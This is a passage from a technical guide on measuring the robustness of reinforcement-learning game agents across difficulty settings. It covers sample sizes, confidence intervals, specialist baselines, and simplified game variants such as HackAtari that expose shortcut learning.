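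Running multiplier 1 twice is a good check. If both runs use the same seeds and the same random keys for the agent's actions, every return should match exactly, unless the hardware introduces small differences. If the runs use different seeds, their averages should differ by no more than the error bars allow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this second type, comparing two samples from the same model.

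### How many episodes

The number of episodes depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the agent reaches some goal, such as defeating a skeleton, in 50% of episodes at one setting and 55% at another. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Miller's sample-size formula, written for language-model questions, works equally well for worlds. Without pairing, it becomes

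n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the denominator is 0.0025. Each setting therefore needs about 1,560 episodes.

| Success rates to tell apart | Episodes per setting |
|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |
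| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many episodes. If success in the same world has a correlation of 0.3 between the two settings, pairing reduces the number from 1,560 to about 1,090. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation and a simulation for linked items. For returns, the tester replaces the bracket with the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation is 12 at both settings, detecting a fall of two points takes about 565 unpaired episodes per setting.

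With a fixed number of episodes, playing each world once is better than playing fewer worlds several times. Repeats average out the luck within a world but not the luck of which worlds were drawn, and a game that generates its own worlds can make a new one for each episode.

### Why more episodes can't replace more agents

If all 1,560 episodes came from a single agent, they would describe that agent well but would be weak evidence about the training method. That is enough if the question is only about that agent, for instance because a studio plans to ship it in a game. But two training runs with identical settings can produce agents with different habits, because chance affects the network's starting weights, the worlds the agent meets in training and the actions it tries. One agent may have learned to sleep behind a stone wall while another sleeps in the open, and only the second will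 suffer badly when damage doubles.

If R agents play E episodes each, the variance of their overall average is roughly

σ²_agent / R + σ²_episode / (R × E)

where σ_agent is the standard deviation of true skill between agents and σ_episode the standard deviation between one agent's episodes. Adding episodes shrinks only the second term. The table uses invented values of 4 and 15.

| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
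|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.3 |

Testing ten agents for 30 episodes each gives a much smaller standard error than testing three agents for 1,000 episodes each, with a tenth of the total episodes. With three agents, the standard error cannot fall below 2.3, however many episodes each agent plays. Training takes far more compute than testing, which is why so many published results use only a few agents.

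The same sample-size calculation works with agents in place of episodes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, found a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two training methods takes 16 runs of each, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99.

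A zero-shot sweep is less demanding, because the same agents play at every value. The tester can work out each agent's own drop and then average the drops. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Return at multiplier 1 | Return at multiplier 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 31 | 13 |
| B | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| C | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The agents differ a lot in skill, with a standard deviation of 4 at multiplier 1, but their drops have a standard deviation of only 1. Treating the two columns as unrelated groups would give the average drop of 13 a standard error of 3.1, while calculating each agent's drop first gives 0.6. Real agents' drops may vary more than this, and if they vary widely, the training method doesn't produce a consistent level of robustness.

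### Error bars from a handful of agents

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one training run "an anecdote". For several runs, it gives the standard interval of the average plus or minus t × s / √R, where s is the standard deviation between agents and R is the number of agents. For 95% confidence, t is 4.3 with three agents, 2.4 with eight and 2.1 with twenty. The three drops above therefore have a 95% interval of 13 ± 2.5.

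*CRAX* (2026) shows how quickly such intervals narrow with more runs. It trained every baseline method 20 times on each of eight simulated control tasks. The interval's half-width was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only a little. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to score similarly, so a narrow interval from three agents can be luck.

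Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for studies with 3 to 10 runs per task. A bootstrap draws a new sample from the existing results, with replacement, recalculates the average and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of those averages. They found that the intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three. Their version also pools runs over many separate tasks. The multipliers in a sweep can't be counted as separate tasks, because the same agents appear at every value.

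For a sweep, it makes more sense to resample whole agents, each with its complete curve. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does something close to this for language-model agents. It draws training runs with replacement, then draws test items within each chosen run, and repeats this 10,000 times. It had only three runs, so about one resample in nine contains the same run three times, and it describes the resulting coverage as approximate.

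An average can also describe the agents poorly. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 control tasks with two algorithms, PPO and SAC. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, but a band of one standard deviation around the average didn't reach the failed runs. They recommend showing the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the runs. These percentiles mean little with three or eight agents, but the tester can draw every agent's curve as a thin line behind the average.

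A Wilson interval suits small samples when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an agent's average stays above a minimum at multiplier 4. *Temporal-Causal Inference* used it on 50 training runs. When all 50 succeeded, the interval for the chance that a new run would succeed was 92.9% to 100%. With three successes in three runs, it would be 44% to 100%.

### Two published designs

Mitsides and colleagues trained eight Craftax agents per method and tested them on 1,024 worlds kept out of training. They used only the original game, but the same design would suit a difficulty sweep. A single agent's 1,024 episodes are enough to distinguish 50% success from about 56%. Their best method's average return had a standard error of 0.49 across the eight agents, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 between agents and a 95% interval of ±1.2. With three agents and the same spread, the interval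 would have been ±3.4.

Huang and colleagues used three runs of 30 test worlds each in Crafter. Their agents learned their skills from scratch at each zombie frequency, so this was a retrained sweep. They matched worlds across methods, which makes the comparison between methods more reliable than the sample size alone would. Still, 90 episodes per setting are only enough to distinguish 50% from about 70%, even assuming no variation between runs. Because language-model agents are expensive to run, the design is reasonable for finding large differences between methods, but it is too small to trace the shape of a difficulty curve.

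The two papers also use "±" differently. Mitsides and colleagues give the standard error, while Huang and colleagues give one standard deviation across runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 times that standard deviation on each side of the mean.

### Reporting the whole curve

It is tempting to reduce a sweep to one number by averaging over the multipliers. Two invented agents show the danger:

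| Damage multiplier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 44 | 43 | 40 | 33 | 25 | 37 |
| Agent E | 48 | 47 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 37 |

Both agents average 37, but agent E collapses at multiplier 4 while agent D still earns more than half its normal return. The average also depends on which values the tester included. Adding an easy setting of 0.125, where D scores 45 and E scores 49, would put E ahead.

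A more robust average can make this worse. Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores so that a few extreme results can't dominate. This is sensible when summarising many tasks, but in a five-value sweep the scores at multiplier 4 are only a fifth of the total, so discarding the bottom quarter removes all evidence of agent E's collapse. If every score equals the average for its multiplier, the interquartile mean is 44.1 for E and 38.8 for D.

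The main result should therefore be the whole curve, with an interval at each value and the number of agents and worlds used. Three other measures are worth reporting with it.

Survival time can change even when the return stays the same. An agent that collects most of its points in the first 1,000 steps may score the same at multipliers 1 and 2, even though its median survival falls from 3,000 steps to 1,200. When many episodes reach the step limit, average survival time understates how long the agent could have lived, so the report should also include the share of episodes that reach it.

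The success rate for each achievement shows which skills changed. In the original Craftax, the method of Mitsides and colleagues raised the average return by about 17% over the strongest baseline, but it raised success at making iron armour from 15% to 47%. In a sweep, the return can similarly fall modestly while one skill nearly disappears. Comparing 65 achievements at four multipliers with the original game makes 260 comparisons, of which about 13 would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. Corrections such as Holm's method control the risk of these false alarms, provided the tester applies them to every comparison and not just the interesting ones.

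The average return over the worst tenth of episodes reveals occasional severe failures. If doubling damage lowers the overall average from 40 to 36 but the worst-tenth average from 22 to 6, the agent usually copes but sometimes dies on the first night. This measure needs many episodes because the worst tenth of 30 is only three episodes, compared with about 102 for a run of 1,024.

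## Separating a harder game from a brittle agent

If zombies hit twice as hard, even a perfect player would die more often and would spend more time hiding and less time mining. To call an agent brittle, the tester therefore has to show that its performance fell by more than the harder game made unavoidable.

### Splitting the drop in two

Let J*(m) be the specialist's average return at multiplier m. The specialist trained at m itself, with the same method and the same amount of practice as the tested agent. The specialist gap is the difference between the two:

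gap(m) = J*(m) − J(π, m)

The tested agent's return is therefore J*(m) − gap(m). Writing this out once for multiplier 1 and once for m, then subtracting, gives

J(π, 1) − J(π, m) = [J*(1) − J*(m)] + [gap(m) − gap(1)]

The first bracket, the difficulty term, is how much the specialists' performance drops between the two settings. The second is how much further the tested agent has fallen behind the specialists.

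Suppose an agent in Crafter earns 20 points at the nominal setting, the same as the specialist there, and 12 at doubled damage. The split depends on a number that the agent's own curve doesn't contain:

| Specialist at doubled damage | Agent's drop | Difficulty term | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | 20 − 13 = 7 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 19 | 8 | 20 − 19 = 1 | 7 − 0 = 7 |

If the specialist scores 13, training at doubled damage adds only one point, so the agent's skill carried over almost completely. If the specialist scores 19, nearly all the points are still attainable at doubled damage, but the agent fails to earn them.

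The gap at multiplier 1 is close to zero when the tested agent trained at that setting, because the specialist is another run of the same training. This gap matters for agents that trained on other settings. In the earlier invented example, the agent trained on random spawn rates scored 38 and 32, and the specialists scored 40 and 34. The agent's gap is two points at both settings, so the difficulty term accounts for its whole six-point drop.

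*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz et al., 2024) calls the specialist gap "generalization regret" and the plain drop "generalization error". In one of its experiments, the test was no harder than training, so difficulty explained none of the drop. An agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze. During training, the colour of the key and door revealed the door's position, but in the test both were always grey. An agent that had played almost perfectly in training had a gap of 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible. An agent that never saw the colours had no gap. Difficulty multipliers seldom isolate the gap this well, because they usually also change the score a good player can get.

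An agent can also be brittle when its score rises. If halving the damage raises the agent's score from 20 to 20.5 and the specialist's from 20 to 21.5, the agent has improved but now trails the specialist by a point.

### What to compare the agent with

A specialist is the most direct baseline, but there are others, and some are much cheaper.

| Baseline | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
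| Specialist | A return that the same training method can reach at this setting | Its training may have gone badly |
| Exact optimal play | The highest possible return | Available only for small or specially built games |
| Scripted player | A cheap player that follows the same rules everywhere | The rules may suit only the original game |
| Human players | The return of players who can change their plans | Slow and expensive, and a good agent may beat them |
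| Random policy | The return that takes no skill | No information about what is achievable |
| Second agent | A direct comparison of two agents' losses | Both agents may be brittle |

The drop in a scripted player's performance is a poor estimate of how much harder a setting makes the game. For example, a script that retreats when it has four health points left can survive another zombie blow at normal damage, but not at doubled damage. A player that retreated earlier would have a smaller drop, so part of the script's drop comes from its own brittleness.

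Humans can make that kind of adjustment, but their scores aren't an upper bound on performance. Hafner's experts earned about 65% of the maximum in Crafter, whereas PPO later reached about 90% in Craftax-Classic. Measured against those experts, the agent's gap would be negative even at the default settings. The same people would also have to play again at doubled damage, because their original scores don't carry over to the new setting. They would need some practice there first, or their results would measure zero-shot performance.

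Training specialists is practical in Craftax-Classic, where five agents at each of five multipliers would take about a day on one processor. Training is slower in full Craftax, so a tester may have to limit specialists to the two or three most important multipliers.

The comparison also helps identify the worst setting. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a program to build mazes for an agent to practise in. A program rewarded only for making the agent fail can put the exit out of reach, so they rewarded it for how much higher a second agent's return was than the first's. An impossible maze then earns the program no reward, because both agents fail.

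A difficulty sweep has the same problem. The agent's lowest score will probably come at a damage multiplier of 5 or more, where one zombie blow kills any unarmoured player, but it may well fall furthest behind a careful player at 2, where such a player can still do well. The maze-building method compared the second agent's best episode with the first agent's average. This gave the maze builder a clearer signal, but it is unsuitable for measurement because two identical agents would show a positive gap. A tester should compare the two agents' averages instead.

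### Comparing the drops of two agents

Sometimes the tester only wants to know which of two agents is more robust. The difficulty term then disappears, because both agents face the same pair of games:

drop of A − drop of B = [gap_A(m) − gap_A(1)] − [gap_B(m) − gap_B(1)]

Suppose doubling damage lowers agent A's score from 20 to 12 and agent B's from 19 to 16. A loses eight points and B loses three, so A's gap to the specialists grows by five points more than B's, whatever the specialists score. If the specialists score 20 at normal damage and 17 at doubled damage, A's gap grows by five points and B's stays the same. If they score 20 and 19, the gaps grow by seven and two. A is the more brittle agent in both cases, but the specialists' scores are needed to tell whether B is brittle too.

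Comparing the drops in the two agents' scores is fair only if the agents score similarly at the nominal setting. A random policy earns so little in Crafter that it can lose at most three points, so its score would drop less than agent A's. An agent that never learned to make iron tools has a smaller version of the same advantage, because it has no points for iron tools to lose when monsters get harder.

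### A game with a known best strategy

In a few games, the best possible score is already known. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) used a family of two-player games for which mathematicians had already worked out perfect play. The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, with pieces spread across them. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins by getting a piece to level K, and the defender wins by destroying every piece first.

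The difficulty for the defender depends on a number called the potential. With nᵢ pieces on level i, it is

φ = Σ nᵢ × 2^−(K − i)

If the total potential φ is below 1 at the start, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential each turn. The other set then has potential below 1/2, and moving its pieces up a level doubles this, so the total stays below 1. A piece on level K would have a potential of 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.

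Difficulty can change while the best result stays the same. Suppose there are three levels above the start and seven pieces on level 0, so φ = 7/8, and the attacker splits the pieces into four and three. If the defender destroys the four, the other three move to level 1 with a potential of 3/4, and the defender is still winning. If the defender destroys the three, the other four move to level 1 with a potential of exactly 1, and a perfect attacker now wins. With only three pieces at the start, φ is 3/8, and the same mistake leaves two pieces on level 1 with a potential of 1/2, so the defender is still winning. A perfect defender wins every game from either start.

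The optimal curve is therefore flat for every potential below 1. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) at a range of potentials and board sizes, with three runs each. All three did noticeably worse at the harder settings. DQN was the steadiest and A2C generally the weakest. A perfect defender would have won every time, so none of this loss came from a drop in the best possible score.

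These defenders were specialists, trained at the settings where they played. In a game without a known solution, a tester would have used their falling scores as J*(m) and attributed the entire drop to the difficulty term. That term therefore combines how much harder the game is to win with how much harder it is to learn. Doubling damage in Crafter could make the game harder to win, harder to learn, or both.

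In the same games, some drops in performance are clearly caused by brittleness. When Raghu and colleagues tested defenders at a potential of 0.99, those trained on the easiest potential did worst. They also trained defenders against a perfect attacker, then switched to a weaker one that deliberately made uneven splits, and the defenders' results got worse. A perfect defender would have kept winning, so the drop was due entirely to a failure in the trained defenders.

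Even when perfect play is known, ranking agents by how often they pick the right move, instead of by their return, can put the weaker agent first. Raghu and colleagues found this when they compared a reinforcement learning agent with a second network, trained to copy the correct moves in positions from the agent's games. The second network chose correctly more often but won less, because it made more of the mistakes that turn a won position into a lost one.

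### When the specialist is badly trained

No agent can beat perfect play on average, so if the tested agent outscores the specialist by more than chance can explain, the specialist must be well short of the best possible return.

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found several cases of this in *Look Around!*. They wrote versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on grids small enough for a computer to list every possible state, and made 60 variants. They added noise to the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so a ghost in a noisy Pac-Man might jump across the board. They drew new noise before each game, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the mild version and 0.5 in the strong one.

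One group of agents trained on the noisy game and another on the ordinary game, and both were tested on the noisy one. The agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two simple methods that store a value for every combination of state and action in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the reported curves average 500 agents. In several variants of all three games, the agents trained without noise scored higher on the noisy game than those trained on it, so the specialist gap was negative. Bono and colleagues call this the indoor-training effect, after tennis players who learn the basics indoors, away from the wind.

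The effect also appeared with more natural changes. In a test with teleporting ghosts, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts beat agents trained with teleporting ones. MIT News describes the same outcome when ghosts moved normally but were more likely to go up and down than left and right.

Exploration may partly explain why the noise-trained agents won in some cases and lost in others. The two groups had tried noticeably different combinations of states and actions where the noise-trained agents won, but mostly the same ones where they lost, so in those cases training with noise had added little experience. The evidence is mixed. The paper reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward, but as it defines these quantities, a positive correlation points in the opposite direction from the group comparison.

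Table-based agents are very different from the networks that play Craftax. As a check, Bono and colleagues trained 50 DQN agents for 10,000 episodes on the Pac-Man grids, and the results were consistent with their other findings. They claim that such cases exist, and they also show cases in which the specialist won. A damage multiplier isn't noise either, since a doubled blow is as predictable as an ordinary one. But an agent that starts training at doubled damage will often die on the first night, before it has found any iron, so it may get little practice with the later parts of the game.

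More practice under harder conditions doesn't always make an agent better at handling them. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart under various amounts of noise, then tested each agent under every amount. Training without noise was almost always best, even for noisy tests. They suspected that the noise-trained agents needed more time, so for noise that pushed on the pole, they extended PPO's training from one million steps to two million, but the agents trained with noise got worse.

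Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause inside the network. They trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks while adding noise to the agents' observations. On the hardest combinations of task and noise, the networks lost much of their ability to learn anything new, or their estimates of future reward grew out of control. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and the advantage of resetting grew with the noise across the three tasks.

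If that last result also holds in a sweep of difficulty multipliers, a specialist trained in the ordinary way will fall further below the achievable score as the setting gets harsher. The difficulty term will then be too large and the gap too small, and the error will grow with the multiplier. An agent could seem robust at a multiplier of 4 only because nobody had trained a good specialist for that setting.

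The outcome also depends on the training method. In *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents operated a desktop computer, in some cases with pop-ups and other interruptions. After reinforcement learning on interrupted desktops, the agent solved 21.7% of 300 interrupted tasks, against 23.7% for an agent trained on quiet ones, a difference of only six tasks. With a second method, training on recordings of successful attempts, the agent trained with interruptions was slightly ahead, at 29.0% to 28.3%. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports a clearer benefit, as noise during training improved language-model agents in both noisy and noise-free tests. A negative gap is therefore possible and the tester should check for it, but there is no reason to expect one everywhere.

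Sometimes the agent trained at the original setting is weak even at that setting. *MDP Playground* (2019) reports that A3C, another standard algorithm, seemed to benefit from random transitions during training, perhaps because it explored too little without them. If harder settings push agents to explore in a similar way, the specialist at doubled damage could beat the tested agent by several points because it is a better player overall. This can be checked by testing the specialist at normal damage. If it also outscores the tested agent there, the tested agent is weak in general, and the gap at doubled damage overstates its brittleness.

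### Building a stronger reference

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, compared robot controllers with reference controllers trained on the very simulator settings used for the comparison. Some references turned out worse than the controller under test. They took several precautions that a game tester can adapt:

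- They started each reference from a copy of the tested controller instead of from scratch.
- They ran both controllers from the same starting states with the same random noise.
- If a reference lost at some setting, they replaced it with another reference that did better there.
- If every reference lost, they counted the gap as zero.

Starting from a copy helps in Crafter because the specialist can already make tools and only has to adapt to the stronger zombies. It may also keep old habits, such as sleeping in the open, so it is worth training some specialists from scratch as well. Counting negative gaps as zero made sense for Muratore and colleagues, who wanted a cautious upper limit on the gap. In a sweep it would create a bias, because two equally good agents will show small positive and negative gaps by chance, and zeroing the negative ones leaves a positive average. The tester should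 report negative gaps as they are.

Replacing a weak specialist requires testing every agent at every setting. Here is an invented example for damage in Crafter:

| Trained at | Return at 1 | Return at 2 | Return at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tested agent) | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 19 | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

At multiplier 4, the specialist scores 8, two points more than the tested agent. But the agent trained at 2 scores 10 there, so it was possible to beat the tested agent by at least four points. The specialist also does poorly at every other setting, which suggests that its training went badly. It is best to report both gaps, two points against the specialist and four against the best available agent.

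Picking the best of several agents as the reference favours one that got lucky in the test. The tester can avoid this by choosing the reference on one set of worlds and measuring the gap between its score and the tested agent's on another. Because both scores are measured, the gap's error bar also has to include the variation between training runs of the reference.

Even the best available agent's score is only a lower limit on what a player could achieve. If the tested agent scores far below it, that is solid evidence that the tested agent is missing points. A small gap is weaker evidence of robustness, because both agents may be missing the same points.

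### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

The gap cannot grow much when every agent scores close to the minimum or the maximum. The Crafter sweep below is invented, except for the random agent's measured score of 2.1 at the nominal setting.

| Damage multiplier | Random policy | Tested agent | Specialist | Gap | Share of the available range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 0.3 | 98% |
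| 1 | 2.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 59% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 67% |

Judged by the gap alone, the agent has trouble at doubled damage and recovers at eight times the damage. In fact almost nobody can earn anything at 8, so the specialist has no room to get far ahead. Bordne and Biedenkapp saw this compression in their noisy control tasks, where more noise pushed all scores towards those of a random agent. They corrected for it by rescaling:

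share = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Their reference was the best configuration they had tested at that task and noise level, while the last column of the table uses the specialist as the reference. Skill can add little to the score at multiplier 8, and rescaling shows that the agent gets only two thirds of that. The random policy has to be run at every multiplier because its score changes too.

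The agent's share of the range between random play and the specialist has a much larger error when that range is small. At multiplier 8, the range is only 1.2 points, so if the agent's true average were 0.3 points higher or lower than measured, its share would be 92% or 42%. At multiplier 2, the same error would move the share by less than two percentage points. A setting where the specialist barely beats random play can't separate robust agents from brittle ones.

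Rescaling doesn't help when both agents score near the maximum. At a quarter of the normal damage, both unlock nearly all 22 achievements, and an agent that walks carelessly among zombies scores almost the same as a cautious one. The tester can still separate them with a measure that isn't close to its maximum, such as the number of steps an agent needs to unlock its first 15 achievements or the health it loses along the way. The tester can also test more values where the specialist's score is far from both the minimum and the maximum. In this example, those are values between 2 and 8, where the specialist's score falls from 19 points to 2.4.

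## Testing the agent on easier versions

Good specialists take a lot of compute to train, and a badly trained one can hide the tested agent's brittleness. Testers can sometimes do without specialists by making the game easier. If zombies hit half as hard and the agent's score falls, added difficulty can't be the reason. The agent must have been relying on some detail of the original game that changed.

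### Why an easier game needs no specialist

Splitting a drop into a difficulty term and a growing gap also works if V(m), the best average return any player could achieve at multiplier m, replaces the specialist's return. V(m) is usually unknown, but if the change doesn't lower it, the difficulty term is zero or negative, so the agent's shortfall, V(m) − J(π, m), has grown by at least the size of the drop. If a Crafter agent falls from 20 points to 17 at half damage, it is at least three points further from the best possible average return than before, whatever that return is.

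A tester therefore has to check that the change makes the game no harder and leaves the maximum score unchanged. One way is to ask whether a player could copy any strategy from the original game and do at least as well with it. Halving zombie damage passes this check. A player could track the health it would have had at normal damage and use that number to choose the same moves as before. It would die no sooner, and every achievement would still be available.

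Removing the zombies fails the check because it makes an achievement impossible in Crafter and can keep the ladders closed in Craftax. A tester who removes them anyway should score both versions only on the achievements that remain possible.

The argument works in one direction only, because an agent whose score rises in an easier game may still have fallen further behind.

### HackAtari

Most of the evidence from simplified games comes from games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Researchers run them through the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test platform for reinforcement learning. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for modifying these games, which initially offered 50 variations of 16 games.

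The platform doesn't include the games' source code, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting its memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, a row of memory cells controls how the cars move. Writing the same number into all of them makes the cars travel in line. As with multipliers, an edit can have no effect. Pong stores the opponent's paddle position in two cells, and the game overwrites one of them at the next step, so only a change to the other works.

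The researchers trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames, with three training runs per game, and then tested them on the variations. They also trained new PPO agents on each variation. For comparison, people practised the original games and then played both versions, with at least three players per game. Here are the average scores for five of the variations:

| Game and change | PPO in the original | Same agents in the variation | PPO trained on the variation | People in the original | People in the variation |
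|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent rests after each shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The agents' average score fell in all nine variations, while the human average rose in eight. The exception was a version of Boxing in which the player can punch with only one arm, which makes the game harder. Some of the human gains are too small to mean much with so few players. In Freeway, people improved by 0.7 points, well within the variation between players, so their scores are only weak evidence that the version with aligned cars is no harder.

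A small drop in score can hide a large failure, as it did in Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice blocks. Holding the blocks still lowered the trained agents' score by only 48 points, but agents trained on still blocks scored 991, more than three times as much as the original agents scored in that easier version.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the specialist comparison gives the wrong answer. The agents trained on the variation also scored 0, so the specialist gap is zero and the whole drop would count as added difficulty. But people found both games much easier, so a game can become easier to play without becoming easier to learn. Delfosse and colleagues explain that people could now walk safely to the end of the level, which the PPO agents had never learned to do because they had never seen a reward for it.

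Kangaroo also breaks the rule about leaving the maximum score intact, because punching monkeys earns points and the easier version removes them. A score of 0 is still a failure, since people scored 12,200 in the same game. But removing the monkeys showed that the agents had never been able to climb to the end of the level, which wasn't apparent from their original score of 1,838.

By 2025, HackAtari had grown to over 224 variations of 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) used it to test agents built with several learning algorithms and network designs, and expanded the comparison with human players. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished the study. Agents of every kind lost much of their performance on simpler versions of the games they had trained on, while people did not.

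There were exceptions, such as StarGunner, a shooting game in which several agents scored far more than usual when the enemy flyers stayed still. The average drop across HackAtari doesn't estimate what a randomly chosen change would do, because someone who suspects a particular weakness can design a variation to expose it.

### The Pong shortcut

Pong is the clearest case, because researchers know which detail the agents relied on. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *HackAtari* followed up on a finding from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which reported that trained agents may position their paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. During training, following either one leads to much the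 same moves and reward.

HackAtari separates the two with a "lazy enemy", which stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. This doesn't change the ball's flight towards the agent, and it leaves the opponent in a worse position for the next shot, so a player who watches the ball should do at least as well as before.

Agents trained on ordinary Pong won that game by 16 points on average but lost by 12.6 against the lazy opponent. Games end when one side reaches 21, so that is a loss of roughly 21 to 8. Agents trained against the lazy opponent won by 18.1, so the variation was winnable and not hard to learn.

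Making Pong harder might never have revealed that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A faster opponent would follow the ball even more closely, so its paddle would be an even better guide to the ball's position. The agent might lose more points, but it would lose them to stronger shots, so the tester would have no reason to suspect the problem.

The agent's input affects whether it learns the shortcut. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on different versions of the Pong screen. All of them won ordinary Pong by the maximum of 21 points. Against the lazy opponent, their results were very different:

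| What the agent receives | Score against the lazy opponent |
|---|---|
| The ordinary screen in shades of grey | −4.4 |
| The objects alone, with the background blacked out | 20.0 |
| A plain white box for each object | 11.3 |
| A list of each object's position and other properties | −21.0 |

The agents that received a list lost every point, even though the list contained the ball's exact position. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image-processing networks favour information from nearby pixels, and the ball is the object that bounces off the agent's paddle. In a list, the opponent's position is as easy to use as the ball's. This can't be the full explanation, because the agents that saw the ordinary screen used the same type of network and still did badly. Blacking out the background also didn't help consistently in other games.

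### Changed amounts, colours and layouts

Only some of HackAtari's variations resemble a difficulty sweep. Stopping the cars in Freeway reduces their speed, removing the barrels from Donkey Kong reduces the number of hazards, and the lazy opponent in Pong reduces the opponent's strength. These changes are similar to setting a difficulty multiplier below 1. If the agent's performance drops on them, the tester learns something about how the agent depends on the game's mechanics.

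Other variations don't change the game's mechanics. When HackAtari made every car in Freeway the same colour, the score of agents trained on the original game fell from 31.4 to 24.6. Agents trained with the recoloured cars scored 32.7, so the change didn't make the game harder. The fall shows that the original agents relied partly on colour to recognise cars. An agent with this weakness could still cope well with faster cars.

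Changing the layout is a different kind of test. HackAtari can put Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze, where the score of agents trained in the original maze fell from 2,312 to 456. The new maze wasn't designed to be easier, but PPO agents trained in it scored 2,228, so difficulty explains very little of the drop. The original agents had apparently memorised a route. Agents are less likely to do this in Crafter, which makes a new map for every episode.

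Random maps don't prevent every shortcut, though. CoinRun is a platform game that generates its levels at random but always puts the coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment, moving the coin to the middle of the level. The agent typically ran past it to the end, even though the coin was now closer to the start and the agent could still run, jump and dodge enemies. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward, which suggests that it had only been hitting the coin by accident.

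An agent made robust to one kind of change may still fail on another. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, blacking out the background made agents much more robust to new colours, but they remained vulnerable to changes in game logic, and altering how the cars moved in Freeway still caused a large drop in performance. An average over all variations could improve through better vision alone, so a tester interested in spawn rates and damage needs to see the results for changed mechanics separately.

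### Atari's built-in modes

Researchers had tested agents on altered Atari games before HackAtari existed. Many of the original games had several modes, and the console had difficulty switches that changed the rules further. The Arcade Learning Environment later added support for both, with 414 combinations across 48 games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, proposed using these combinations to test how well agents generalise. One advantage of the modes over HackAtari's variations is that game designers made them decades ago to entertain people, not to expose weaknesses in artificial agents.

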